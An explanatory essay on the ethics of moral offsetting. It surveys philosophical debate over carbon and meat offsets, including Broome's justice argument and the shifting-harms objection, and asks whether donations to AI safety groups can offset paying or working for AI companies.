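# Carbon and meat offsetting as models for offsetting contributions to AI acceleration

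## What is moral offsetting, and what would it mean for AI?

Moral offsetting means pairing a harmful act with a beneficial one of at least equal size, with the aim of making the harmful act permissible. Carbon offsetting is the best-known example. Philosophers have argued about moral offsetting since the 2010s, mostly in the context of flights and driving, and less often meat. A few people have begun to apply the idea to artificial intelligence.

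The usual example of offsetting is a flight. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson describe Nikita, who wants a holiday in Thailand but worries about the effects of her flight's emissions, particularly on the world's poor. She flies from London anyway, and gives money to an organisation that plants enough trees to capture at least as much greenhouse gas. They estimate that a return trip to Bangkok causes about 0.0009 expected deaths, or the loss of about two weeks of life (the inputs they list multiply out to nearer 0.0014). Trees remove greenhouse gas from the air, while other carbon offsets prevent emissions, as Elson (2024) notes in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*.

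*Moral Offsetting* (Foerster, 2019) describes Jeff, who used to avoid meat because producing it harms animals. He calculates that a year of eating meat does as much harm as a $200 gift to animal welfare charities would prevent. He would rather pay, so he now eats meat and gives $200 a year more than he otherwise would. *Ethics Offsets* (Alexander, 2015) earlier described a meat eater who funds lobbying for cage-free eggs. Alexander was less certain about this case than about offsetting a flight, which seemed plainly acceptable.

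Moral offsetting for AI has at least one real example. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, Ladish (2023) announced a plan to spend $480 on two years of OpenAI's chatbot and to give $240 each to GovAI, which works on AI regulation, and MIRI, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Ladish chose the one-to-one ratio without a calculation, because it seemed like a natural number.

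Someone at a leading AI company who believes that the work brings dangerous systems closer could do the same on a larger scale, by giving part of their salary or shares to AI safety groups. Plenty of money is available for this. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reported that about half the staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, take part in its programme for donating shares, and that the company adds one or three shares for each one they pledge. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* named AI safety nonprofits among the likely recipients, along with political campaigns and global health charities. Both accounts describe the giving as philanthropy, which is not necessarily offsetting. An offset presumably has to be something the person would not otherwise have done, as Askell (2016) pointed out in *Can we offset immorality?*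 By that standard, an employee who would give away a tenth of any salary, from any employer, is not offsetting anything.

AI acceleration means making more capable AI arrive sooner, for example by paying, funding or working for a company that builds it. A safety donation is a gift to research, policy or advocacy work that aims to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

### What counts as an offset

Writers define moral offsetting differently. For John and colleagues, an offset is a separate action, at least as beneficial as the original was harmful, which the agent performs with the intention of making the original permissible. They also require that the agent initially had a permissible and less harmful alternative. *Moral offsetting*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, instead describes the practice as undoing wrongs in one area, chiefly by donating to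 charities that work in that area. Adopting that definition means accepting that the payment undoes the wrong and that it has to go to the same cause, both of which critics dispute.

Foerster defines offsetting more narrowly, with three conditions. First, the bad act must still do harm even when the good act accompanies it. Otherwise, a parent who picks up a child from soccer practice would count as offsetting the wrong of having left her there. Second, it must be possible to do the good act without the bad one. A rescuer who can only reach five people in danger by stepping on a bystander's foot is not offsetting. Third, the person must do the good act for the sake of offsetting.

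Requiring that some harm remain has an odd result, which Foerster spelled out in a blog post, *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019). If carbon offsets stop a flight's emissions from doing any harm, then carbon offsetting is not moral offsetting. It is more like repairing a car's bad brakes before driving it, which nobody would describe as a benefit outweighing a harm. The wider definition that John and colleagues use has the advantage of covering flights, meat and AI together, and it leaves open whether carbon offsets really prevent the harm.

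It is unclear whether the lab employee can meet Foerster's requirement that the good act be possible without the bad one. A subscriber could give $20 a month to a safety group without subscribing, but an employee whose donations come out of an AI company's shares perhaps could not give as much in any other job. John and colleagues consider a similar case, a business trip that earns the money for its own carbon offset. They doubt that this is offsetting and suspect that the traveller is just choosing the lesser evil.

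### Three claims that people run together

A person who says "I offset my flight" could be making a claim about effects, that the flight and the trees together leave the world no worse. In the simple version given by Baras (2022) in *Carbon Offsetting*, if I cause one unit of greenhouse gas to be removed for every unit I cause to be emitted, my net influence on the atmosphere is zero. Deigan (2021), in *Offsetting Harm*, describes the general pattern, in which someone does something that increases a harm while their total contribution to that harm stays neutral or even falls.

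The person could also mean that the offset makes the flight permissible. This is a moral claim, and the arithmetic alone does not establish it. According to John and colleagues, Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity appear to accept that emitting and then offsetting has the same outcome as not emitting, but deny that the two are always morally equivalent. Baras uses "moral equivalence" for the thesis that someone who offsets is in the same moral position as someone who never emitted. If this is true, an average American can keep emitting more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, over three times the global average, and reach that position by paying $210. Equivalence is a stronger thesis than permissibility, since an act can be permissible and still be worse than abstaining.

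Or the person could mean that someone who has done the harm ought to offset it. One can believe this and still think the original act was wrong. A careless driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg ought to pay the hospital bill, but paying it doesn't make the carelessness permissible. Baras holds a similar view about carbon, concluding that we should offset our emissions but that avoiding them is morally preferable.

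Foerster raises the possibility that a good act might leave the bad act wrong but cancel the blame, so that the person is morally no worse than if they had done neither. Jeff would then still do wrong at dinner, but his character would be no worse overall. The debate over carbon is mainly about whether offsetting makes an act permissible, and "moral offsetting" has that sense unless a writer specifies otherwise.

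Ladish argued that offsetting is better than contributing to a harm and doing nothing about it, that it helps people notice what they contribute to, and that a public commitment might encourage others to coordinate. Ladish did not claim that $480 cancels the harm of the subscription, and did not criticise subscribers who give nothing.

### Four kinds of offset

John and colleagues classify offsets by what they do for the victim. In their example, Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. If he catches it before it lands, dropping it does her no harm. This is harm prevention, and a real example is a filter that traps carbon in a factory's smokestack.

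Suppose instead that the brick lands and breaks a bone. Hiroki pays Gemma's hospital bills, helps around her house and gives her some cash besides. These are compensatory offsets, because they benefit the same person he injured. In the authors' view he has still harmed and wronged her, however much he pays. (The categories can overlap a little. If the hospital treatment lets Gemma heal faster, it also prevents part of the harm.)

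Hiroki might also do nothing for Gemma and donate to Steel Toes International, a fictional charity that protects the feet of bricklayers. This would be an on-target offset, because the donation spares other people a similar injury. If he gave the money to UNICEF instead, it would help different people with different problems, so the offset would be off-target.

Jeff's $200 donation is on-target because it spares some animals, though not the ones he eats. Had he given it to an anti-malaria charity, it would have been off-target. John and colleagues know of no off-target example that people ordinarily call offsetting, which suggests that most of us expect the payment to resemble the harm in some way. They class Nikita's trees as on-target, while John Broome and other defenders of carbon offsetting regard such offsets as harm prevention. Much of the dispute over carbon offsetting is about which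 view is right. There is no agreement yet on how to classify a safety donation. That depends on whether it lowers the same risk that the subscription or the job raised, or a different one.

### Consequences, victims and prospects

Consequentialists judge an act only by how good its results are. Maximising consequentialists permit only the best available option, while satisficing consequentialists permit any option that is good enough. For both, who benefits and who is harmed makes no difference in itself. Non-consequentialists think other things matter too. Kant, for instance, held that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means, whatever good would come of it, and many non-consequentialists think the size of a benefit to one person cannot by itself justify a harm to another. They therefore see an important difference between paying Gemma and paying to protect bricklayers who have never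 met her, whereas a consequentialist will mainly want to know which payment does more good.

A second distinction is between judging an act ex ante, by the prospects it gives people beforehand, and judging it ex post, by who is actually harmed. A person's prospect is the range of outcomes they face, with the probabilities that the available evidence supports. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has no victim ex post, but ex ante gave everyone on the road a worse prospect.

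The two ways of judging can lead to very different verdicts on an offset. Suppose a motorist's speeding adds a one-in-a-million chance of death for each resident of a town, and the motorist then pays for a safer crossing that lowers each resident's chance by the same amount. No resident is more likely to die than before. Yet if the car does kill someone, the crossing may have saved somebody else, or nobody. Judged ex ante, the crossing resembles Hiroki catching the brick, so John and colleagues call this sort of offset "ex ante harm prevention". It seems more like the donation to the bricklayers if we judge it ex post. The harm that worries people in the AI case is also a small added risk, a very small change in the chance of a catastrophe.

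### Does AI acceleration do harm?

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from the premise that powerful general AI systems would pose very substantial risks. The leading companies are competing to build such systems quickly, and most of their jobs speed this up, either directly through research and engineering or indirectly through marketing, product work and attracting investors. Faster development leaves everyone less time to reduce the risks. Customers contribute by providing revenue. Ladish granted that $20 a month is very little to a company that spends hundreds of millions on training models, but still considered it a contribution.

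Many people reject this, for different reasons. Those who see no serious danger in advanced AI will probably welcome faster progress because its benefits come sooner. Others accept the danger but doubt that slowing down would help. 80,000 Hours points out that computing power might keep accumulating during a delay, making progress more abrupt when it resumed. An unusually responsible company might also make things safer by staying ahead of careless ones. Some jobs inside these companies aim directly at safety or security, though this work is hard to separate from work that speeds up AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made models easier to control, arguably also sped up the whole field.

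Another reply is that someone else will take the job if one person turns it down, but 80,000 Hours finds this weak because the company presumably made its offer to the candidate it expected to do the work best. The guide advises, as a rule of thumb, against work whose primary effect is acceleration, but it allows for exceptions. On subscriptions, a commenter on Ladish's post guessed that steady product income might, if anything, make OpenAI less reckless than relying on venture capital would.

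Offsetting is an issue only for people who think there is something to offset. John and colleagues assume that Nikita's flight would be wrong without the trees, and Foerster assumes the same of Jeff's meat without the donation. For AI, the assumption would be that paying or working for an AI company adds to a danger, and would be wrong without an offset. An engineer who took the job believing it lowers the danger has, in their own view, nothing to offset, and can give to safety groups for the same reasons as anyone else.

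## Why does John Broome think offsetting discharges a duty of justice?

In 2012, John Broome, an Oxford moral philosopher who trained as an economist, defended carbon offsetting in a lecture at the University of Michigan and in his book *Climate Matters*. He concluded that people in rich countries have a duty of justice to add no net greenhouse gas to the air, and that they can fulfil it for a few hundred dollars a year.

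### Justice and goodness

In his lecture *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, Broome (2012) distinguishes two kinds of moral duty. A duty of goodness is a duty to make the world better, and we owe it to no one in particular. We owe a duty of justice to particular people, who have a right to it and whom we wrong if we don't fulfil it. Few people agree with the eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin, who denied that there was a difference and thought that anyone who could make better use of your horse than you can has a right to it.

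Broome illustrates a conflict between justice and goodness with a surgeon who has five patients, each of whom will die without a new organ. The surgeon could save all five by killing one innocent visitor to the hospital. This would improve the world, but it would still be wrong. Broome infers that the duty not to harm people requires more than weighing harms against benefits, because by that standard the surgeon ought to kill. The duty has exceptions, such as self-defence, and he admits that he can't say exactly where its limits are. But he writes in the book that when justice and goodness conflict, "justice most often wins" (quoted in Lawford-Smith 2016, *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All-Things-Considered?*).

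An offset therefore has to do more than outweigh the harm.

Broome thinks goodness requires individuals to do very little about their own emissions, because a few hundred dollars would do far more good at a tuberculosis charity than spent on those emissions. Goodness might require you to turn off the light when you leave a room, but any more serious duty has to come from justice. He thinks individuals can do more about climate change by pressing their governments to act, and he doesn't present offsetting as a solution to it.

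### The non-identity problem

Many of the victims of climate change are not yet born, which makes it harder to say that anyone wrongs them. Broome imagines Sarah, who lives 150 years from now and has a worse life because our generation let climate change continue. If we had cut our emissions sharply instead, people would have travelled less and lived in different places. Many would have had children with different partners, and the rest would have conceived at different times. A different sperm or egg makes a different person, so within a couple of generations the whole population would have been different people, and Sarah would never have existed. We could not have given her a better life by emitting less, so she can't claim that we violated her right to one.

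This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made prominent. Broome accepts that it largely excuses a generation from injustice towards people in the distant future. It doesn't excuse the generation from its duty of goodness, because the people who do live will have much worse lives than people could have had. It gives a single person little excuse even for injustice. If you alone stopped emitting, he says, you would probably change the identities of only a few people in the next few generations. Most of the people your emissions would harm will exist whatever you do, and some of them are alive now.

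Individuals may have more of an excuse than the lecture allows, at least for harm to distant generations. In a later essay, *The focus on emissions* (Broome, 2023), he says that cancelling one trip might prevent a hurricane from sweeping through a city in a hundred years, or divert one onto a worse track. A hurricane in a different place would change who meets whom and when they conceive, and so, by the reasoning about Sarah, who is born.

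### How much harm does one person do?

The lecture relies on a rough calculation by David Frame of Victoria University in New Zealand. An average person born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a lifetime, which will warm the atmosphere by about half a billionth of a degree. Using the World Health Organization's predictions of deaths from climate change, Broome estimates that these emissions will shorten people's lives by some months in total. Each year of emissions takes away a day or two. (Elsewhere in the lecture he supposes that his listeners emit twenty or thirty tonnes a year, which would add up to 800 tonnes in about half a lifetime.)

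His later estimates vary more. In the 2023 essay, emitting a tonne takes away about four hours of life on average, so a European who emits 560 tonnes takes away about three months. The same emissions do over $100,000 of damage if each tonne does $185 of damage, as economists recently estimated. In *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, Broome (2024) summarises an estimate that the average American takes away about half a year of life if the world responds to climate change moderately strongly, and six or seven years if it responds very weakly. The harm one person does therefore depends heavily on what everyone else does. This uncertainty does not undermine the argument from justice, which only requires that the harm is not trivial.

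### Why the harm is an injustice

Some harms are not unjust. Broome can't define the boundary, so he lists seven features that, taken together, place the harm from emissions on the side of injustice:

1. It results from something people do, such as driving a car. Failing to give to the poor is different, because it only leaves a harm in place.
2. It is serious.
3. It is not accidental. Few people in rich countries are ignorant of the greenhouse effect, even if they don't emit in order to hurt anyone.
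4. The emitters do not compensate the victims.
5. Most people emit for their own benefit.
6. The victims do little harm in return. Drivers in a traffic jam all delay one another, whereas rich people's emissions mostly harm the poor and future generations.
7. The emitters could easily reduce it.

The fifth feature leads to an exception. According to Lawford-Smith, Broome allows that someone who devotes all their resources to doing good has a good case for not offsetting, because their emissions are either not clearly unjust or justified by the much greater good that results.

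The seventh depends partly on offsetting itself. Broome says reducing emissions is easy mainly because offsets are cheap. If offsets didn't work, getting to zero would be very hard, and people would have a better excuse for the emissions they couldn't avoid.

### Why offset instead of compensating?

Someone who accepts that emitting is unjust might try to compensate the victims. This looks cheap because most of the harm is far in the future, so money set aside now can earn interest first. Broome cites the economist William Nordhaus, who calculated that $7.40 invested at 5.5 percent a year would compensate for a tonne of carbon dioxide. At that rate, a couple of hundred dollars would cover a year's emissions.

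Broome rejects compensating the victims of emissions for two reasons. First, they are a large part of the world's population over a long period, and no emitter can pay each of them. An international scheme might provide a kind of surrogate compensation by paying whole populations, but the second problem is that nobody knows how much emitters owe. The $185 a tonne Broome used in 2023, for example, is twenty-five times Nordhaus's $7.40.

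Broome recommends avoiding the harm to begin with. People should start with the steps that require little sacrifice, such as wasting less energy and eating less meat. These steps won't bring anyone's emissions to zero, because making almost anything people buy uses fossil fuels. They can offset the rest, unit for unit. The molecules they subtract need not be the ones they emitted, since either would warm the climate equally. On balance the offsetter adds nothing, and so does no harm through climate change. In a passage from the book that *Carbon Offsetting* quotes, Broome says of such emissions, "You therefore do no injustice by them."

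On this view, offsetting prevents harm, as Hiroki does by catching the brick, rather than compensating for it. It also requires less knowledge than compensation, because you need to know only how many tonnes you emit, not how much harm they do. Broome grants that even the tonnage is hard to work out, because it includes emissions from the energy used to make everything you consume, and he suggests overestimating to be safe.

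You could remove the gas yourself by growing trees. This is a form of sequestering, which means taking out as much of the harmful thing as you put in. But trees die and release their carbon, so someone would have to keep replanting the forest forever. Broome thinks it more practical to pay a company to prevent emissions elsewhere, for example by building wind farms or supplying efficient cooking stoves in Africa and Asia. He calls this preventive offsetting. It is also called forestalling, which means getting someone else not to cause an equal harm. In 2012, responsible companies charged around $10 a tonne, or a few hundred dollars for a year's emissions. In 2023, Broome still put the price at around $10 a tonne, but he expected it to rise dramatically as buyers used up the cheap opportunities.

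Greenpeace spokesman Charlie Kronick objected in 2007 that once you have put a tonne of carbon dioxide into the atmosphere, no offset can stop it from changing the climate. Broome replied that if you subtract another tonne at the same time, your actions together don't change the climate, so the tonne you emitted doesn't change it either. The last step is debatable, since two things can each have an effect and still cancel out. But he adds that what matters is that *you* don't change the climate, and this doesn't depend on that step. It does depend on subtracting the tonne at the same time, and on counting a tonne that someone else never emits as a tonne removed. Some campaigners remain unconvinced, and EIA UK's *2026 EIA Position on Carbon Credits and Offsetting* (2026) calls offsetting "fundamentally flawed".

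Broome acknowledged to his audience that it is difficult to be sure the reduction you pay for happens, but left the problem for the discussion afterwards. In a review of Broome's book *Climate Matters*, the philosopher Dale Jamieson (2014) thought that it also made too little of this problem. He objected that you would need perfect knowledge of what others would otherwise have burned to offset burning coal perfectly by paying them not to burn theirs. INET Oxford's *The Oxford Offsetting Principles* (2024) reports continuing doubts about many carbon credits.

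### Cripps's criticism and Broome's answer

Cripps (2016), in *On Climate Matters*, argues that if it is acceptable to forestall emissions, for example by paying for a wind farm so that other people emit less, then other actions are probably acceptable too. These could include funding research into green technology, persuading neighbours to give up their cars, or lobbying for a change in policy. They might even include funding adaptation, which protects people from the effects of warming without reducing it.

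She compares this to someone who wants to hold loud parties on Friday nights, which would distress a neighbour. The host could cancel the parties, or pay the students on the neighbour's other side not to hold even louder ones on Saturdays, which is like forestalling. The host could also soundproof the walls, which is like adaptation and seems, if anything, less dubious than paying the students.

The obvious objection is that research and lobbying often achieve nothing. Cripps replies that ordinary offsets are uncertain too, so the difference is one of degree, and a person could allow for it by giving more as the uncertainty grows. Another problem is that adaptation may protect different people from those the emissions harm. Cripps claims only that Broome has no principled reason to accept forestalling and exclude these methods, not that any of them is acceptable. If she is right, his argument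 may also allow people to offset by funding research, policy and advocacy, which are what safety donations pay for.

Cripps also argues that Broome's view makes having a child an injustice, because the child and its descendants will predictably emit greenhouse gases and no parent can offset all of those emissions. She takes the severity of this conclusion as a reason to re-examine his account of harm.

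According to the book, each emitter harms each victim imperceptibly, but the serious harm some victims already suffer shows that these tiny harms can add up to a large total. Cripps responds by distinguishing the total harm that billions of emitters do to a single victim from the total harm that one emitter does to everyone. Both totals are large, but neither shows that I do significant harm to any particular person, which is what the ordinary rule against harming people forbids. She thinks that if the injustice comes from what we all do together, it is unclear why my main duty should be to bring my own emissions to zero. It might instead be to promote collective action.

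Broome (2016), in *A Reply To My Critics*, answered that the harm done by cumulative emissions is roughly proportional to their quantity, so each person's emissions do harm and each rich person's are an injustice. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one person's emissions make no difference. But proportionality alone does not answer Cripps's point about the two sums, because one person's share of the harm could still be spread imperceptibly over billions of people.

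A better answer may be that each emitter imposes a small risk of serious harm. The four hours per tonne is an average, and as Broome says, a particular tonne may kill many people or harm nobody. Broome (2019) gives this answer in *Against Denialism*, arguing that a person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm, meaning harm averaged over the possible outcomes. But this answer makes offsetting harder to defend, because if small changes to the atmosphere can move a storm, an emission may harm one person while its offset spares another. *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* argues that his case against those who deny individual harm is in tension with his defence of offsetting.

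Lawford-Smith objects to the duty itself. She argues that people in many countries can't avoid taking part in some injustice, and that no one can have a duty to do what isn't feasible. Morality can at most require them to minimise injustice, and offsetting may not be the best way to do that. Broome replies that a tonne of emissions does much more harm than it costs the emitter to avoid, so very few rich people have an excuse.

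### Emissions already in the air

Broome's arithmetic is simplest for someone who offsets from birth, but nobody does. About a fifth of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries or longer, so their emissions from before they began offsetting continue to do harm. In *Offsetting and Past Emissions*, Tank (2026) therefore distinguishes "present net zero", where a person's offsets balance their current emissions, from "lifetime net zero", where their offsets balance everything they have ever emitted. He argues that justice requires lifetime net zero.

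A forty-year-old who has emitted ten tonnes a year since birth and now offsets all new emissions is at net zero today but still has 400 tonnes to account for, which would cost $4,000 to offset at Broome's 2012 price. Cutting emissions can't clear this backlog, because it can only bring new emissions down to zero. The person's net emissions have to fall below zero for a while, and only offsetting can do that. For almost everyone, then, offsetting is a duty of justice that living frugally can't fulfil.

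Tank also thinks offsetting achieves less than Broome's argument suggests, because someone who has emitted in the past can never fully stop harming. Reaching lifetime net zero satisfies only a duty to harm as little as possible. Cripps had raised a similar problem about the elderly, whose early emissions may have contributed to suffering that no offset can now prevent. She suggested that paying for adaptation might be the closest they can come to making up for it.

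### What the conclusion depends on

If someone pairs a harmful act with an offset, Broome's argument shows that they do no injustice only if:

- the act would be unjust solely because of the harm it does to other people;
- the act and the offset change the same quantity in opposite directions, and the harm depends only on the total, so that the pair leaves nobody worse off;
- the person can measure what they add, or safely overestimate it;
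- the offset takes effect before the harm is done;
- preventing someone else from adding a unit is as good as removing one;
- the reduction really happens, lasts, and would not have happened without the payment.

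## Does offsetting leave no one worse off, or does it move harm to other people?

Broome's argument assumes that the harm from emissions depends only on the total amount of greenhouse gas in the air. This is roughly right for the world as a whole over a long period, but where a particular storm strikes depends on very small differences in the atmosphere, and even an offset flight makes such a difference. Some philosophers conclude that people who offset still harm some people while sparing others. If so, people who offset have not fulfilled a duty they owe to each person separately.

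### The chaotic-weather objection

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small changes in it grow into large ones. John and colleagues cite the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who thought that small differences in overall weather patterns double about every three days, or grow roughly a thousandfold in a month. Lorenz asked whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. John and colleagues say it can't, because a wing flap has too little energy to overcome the viscosity of the air, but adding several kilograms of carbon dioxide in one place and removing them in another could set off a tornado.

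Suppose Nikita's plane emits carbon over the Atlantic in May, and her trees start absorbing it in the Congo Basin in June. The emissions and the absorption alter the weather in different ways that don't cancel out. Decades later, cyclones and heatwaves will strike at different times and places than if she had stayed at home. Some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and vice versa. Broome himself made this point in 2019, arguing that a Sunday drive changes who will be at risk from cholera in the distant future.

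John and colleagues argue that Nikita harmed people even though nobody could foresee or trace these deaths. They give the example of an inventor's machine with a single button. Pressing it sets off countless hidden mechanisms that eventually kill a random person in a nearby town. Whoever presses the button harms that person, however obscure the process. If obscurity excused Nikita, it would also excuse people who don't offset, because their emissions do harm in the same untraceable way.

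Stefánsson (2022), in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, independently reached the same conclusion and used it to argue that offsetting doesn't fulfil Broome's duty of justice. Greenhouse gases make extreme weather more frequent, so a drive is more likely to cause a disaster than to prevent one. A motorist who drives and then offsets may cause one storm, E, and prevent another, F. The two storms would hurt different people, so preventing F doesn't help E's victims or fulfil the motorist's duty not to harm them.

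Offsetting in advance doesn't solve this problem. Stefánsson imagines a "super baby" who offsets a whole lifetime's emissions and goes for a drive twenty years later. The drive may still cause a storm that hurts someone, and that person is probably not among those the early offsets protected. He allows for rare exceptions. If your neighbour is about to drive the same route at the same time in a similar car, and you pay him to stay at home, you may prevent the very harm your own drive would have done.

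### Barry and Cullity's reply

Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity argued that people can avoid imposing any risk by removing as much greenhouse gas as they emit. *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* (Barry and Cullity 2022) defends this argument against Stefánsson's criticism. Barry and Cullity accept that someone who emits and offsets will probably change who gets hurt. But they think an act imposes a risk on you only if it worsens your prospects, and an act can change who gets hurt without worsening anyone's prospects.

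Suppose a lottery will decide which of a hundred people suffers some harm. Each person's number is on a ball in a bag, and you shake the bag just before the draw. There is then a 99 percent chance that the harm will fall on someone other than the person who would otherwise have been drawn. But each person's chance of being harmed is still one in a hundred, as it was before you shook the bag, so you have imposed no risk on anyone.

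Their other example is a river where motorboats from an upstream town discharge a toxin that endangers people downstream. Meg takes her motorboat out, but also runs an extractor that removes as much toxin as she adds. Peg goes rowing and adds none. Both may change who falls ill, since even Peg's oars stir the toxin already in the water, but neither makes anyone downstream more likely to fall ill.

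Suppose Greg pollutes Meg's river with his motorboat and runs his extractor on another river. He adds no toxin overall, but he worsens the prospects of everyone downstream on Meg's river and improves the prospects of people on the other. It is hard to see how protecting the second group could justify endangering the first.

Stefánsson thinks people who offset their emissions are like Greg, whereas Barry and Cullity think they can be like Meg. Barry and Cullity trace the disagreement to an ambiguity in the claim that offsetters make it more likely that some people will suffer extra harm. The claim could mean that somebody will probably suffer a harm they would otherwise have escaped, which is true of both offsetting and shaking the bag. Or it could mean that there are particular people whom the offsetter is more likely to harm than to spare. This is true of Greg, but not of someone who buys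 enough offsets at the right times, because nobody can tell in advance who will benefit or be harmed.

This reply relies on our ignorance, since a being who knew the position of every molecule could identify the victims of Nikita's flight. Barry and Cullity respond that we judge recklessness by the evidence a person can reasonably be expected to have. Someone who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if a ballistics expert who knew the exact angle could have predicted that the bullet would miss everyone.

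They defend only sequestering, not forestalling. They also don't claim that an act that imposes no risk is morally unproblematic, only that it isn't reckless or negligent.

### The mercenary and the vest

John and colleagues test this kind of reasoning with a mercenary, Carolina, whom a repressive government has sent to kill civilians. Her colleagues are shooting at a crowd sheltering beside a wall. Carolina fires several rounds almost straight up, so that they will come down on the crowd about thirty seconds later. Then she has a change of heart and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Someone will put it on, but she doesn't know who. From her point of view, the vest lowers each civilian's risk of death by as much as her bullets raised it.

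No one's prospects are worse than if she had neither fired nor thrown the vest, yet she clearly acts wrongly. John and colleagues add that her act would still be wrong if the crowd numbered ten billion and the bullets' path were as complicated as the effects of carbon emissions. They conclude that restoring everyone's prospects is not enough to make a harmful act permissible.

Barry and Cullity can accept that conclusion, since they never said it was enough. They could also say that Carolina's act is wrong because she was trying to kill people, while Nikita only wants a holiday. John and colleagues doubt that any principled theory could condemn Carolina and permit carbon offsetting, because the two cases have the same causal structure. But an intention to kill is not part of the causal structure, and many non-consequentialists think intentions matter.

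A fairer test would remove the intention. Imagine a wedding guest who fires into the air for fun, then hands out enough helmets to lower everyone's risk by as much as the falling bullets raised it. Many people would probably still object, especially if a bullet killed someone, but the verdict is less obvious than in Carolina's case. The guest's case is also much more like flying.

### One bag or two?

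*Why Offsetting Is Not Like Shaking a Bag* (2023), Stefánsson and Mac Willners's reply to Barry and Cullity, gives an alternative example, which Elson quotes. Two bags contain identical sets of balls. Most of the balls represent the people of the world, and the rest are blank. Anyone drawn from the first bag suffers a harm, and anyone drawn from the second receives a benefit. Drawing from both leaves the expected total of harm unchanged, but the person who benefits will almost certainly not be the person who suffers. Stefánsson and Mac Willners think there is a strong moral reason not to draw. Nobody has to suffer in this example, unlike in the original lottery, where someone suffers whatever you do.

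Barry and Cullity (2023), in *Another Shake of the Bag*, replied that this objection misses the point of their lottery example, which they used only to illustrate the difference between changing who is harmed and worsening someone's prospects. Evidence that offsetters change who is harmed is not evidence that they worsen anyone's prospects.

That is a fair answer, but in the two-bag example a person's prospect changes even though their expected outcome does not. Someone who was safe before the draw now has a small chance of harm and an equal chance of benefit, so the range of possible outcomes is wider. The weather may be different because, as Elson points out, the benefit from an offset is itself the prevention of a harm. If everyone already has some chance of being hit by a tornado, and the offset lowers that chance by as much as the flight raises it, each person's chance does not change.

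### Is there a natural distribution of harm?

Elson accepts that people who offset their emissions move harm from some people to others, but argues that this is not unjust. He had flown from London to Montreal, emitting 2.09 tonnes, and could offset the trip for £14.61. He compares three options: staying at home, flying and spending the £14.61 on a drink at the airport, and flying and spending it on the offset. To put the objection as strongly as possible, he assumes that each choice has definite victims.

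| Choice | Jessica, 2027 | Sumaiya, 2057 | Alex, 2087 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | safe | tornado | safe |
| Fly and buy a drink | tornado | safe | tornado |
| Fly and offset | tornado | safe | safe |

The offset brings the number of tornadoes back down to one, but that tornado hits Jessica, who would have been safe if he had stayed at home. (In a fuller version, the offset disturbs the earlier weather too, and the tornado hits Will in 2030 instead of Jessica. That doesn't help, because Will would also have been safe.)

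Elson's first defence is that nobody could know any of this beforehand. He compares the situation to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Everyone behind the veil could reasonably accept a flight paired with an offset, because it leaves their risk unchanged, but they couldn't reasonably accept extra risk for someone else's holiday. Jessica couldn't accept even the offset flight if she knew she would be the victim.

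Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, finds not knowing whom you harmed a poor excuse. It means you can't compensate them, which seems to add a second injustice rather than remove the first. This is a good reply to someone who offers ignorance as an excuse for a wrong, but Elson claims that there is no wrong when the risks are equal.

Elson's other defence is that no distribution of tornadoes is the natural one. Suppose he learns that an air-conditioning unit in his classroom will explode and injure the student sitting under it, and that he can't warn anyone. If he knew which unit it was, it would be unjust to ask another student to swap seats with the one beneath it. But suppose he doesn't know, and the class is playing musical chairs. Whether he stops the music now or in thirty seconds will decide who gets hurt, but neither choice wrongs anyone, and neither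 is the natural course of events. Elson thinks the atmosphere is like this game. He changes the weather by going to the supermarket tonight instead of tomorrow, and he can't opt out, since even his death would change it.

Mintz-Woo replies that there is still a default. If you can't decide whether to buy a lottery ticket, the default is not to buy one, and it would be strange to object that you have been spending money all your life. Many non-consequentialists also think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that someone who flies and offsets does harm, while someone who stays at home may allow it.

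Elson (2024) replies in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns about Shifting Harms* by distinguishing the level of emissions from their distribution. He accepts that there may be a default level, which an offset can restore, but denies that there is a default distribution. Because money kept at home affects nobody, he changes the example so that all money has to go into one of two investment accounts. The accounts have similar expected returns but affect different people in unpredictable ways, and neither is the default.

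Elson is right that nobody can avoid changing the distribution of weather, but this may not answer the point about doing and allowing. Someone who stays at home moves storms around by walking and breathing, which are hard to avoid, while a holiday flight is optional. Elson himself has some hesitation, and calls staying at home the morally safer option because there are credible arguments that flying and offsetting is unjust and no similar arguments against staying at home.

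### Does the delay matter?

Burning petrol adds greenhouse gas to the air at once, while a newly planted tree takes decades to absorb it. Until then, the air holds more gas than it would have without the drive and the offset. This slightly raises the risk to people who live soon and slightly lowers it for people who live later. The offsetter therefore looks like Greg, but with two generations instead of two rivers.

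Barry and Cullity accept that for most people there will be such a period, but they calculate that its effect is tiny. They start from Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions take away about six months of life in total, which assumes that the gas stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. If someone emits for 75 years and each year's offsets take effect a year late on average, each year's emissions do harm for one year instead of 1,000. The total harm is then a thousandth of six months, or a little over four hours of life.

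They doubt that an activity with so little expected harm, spread over a lifetime, needs more justification than convenience or enjoyment. For comparison, they estimate that an average American's driving over fifty years takes about 80 hours of life from pedestrians, counting only those aged 19 or under.

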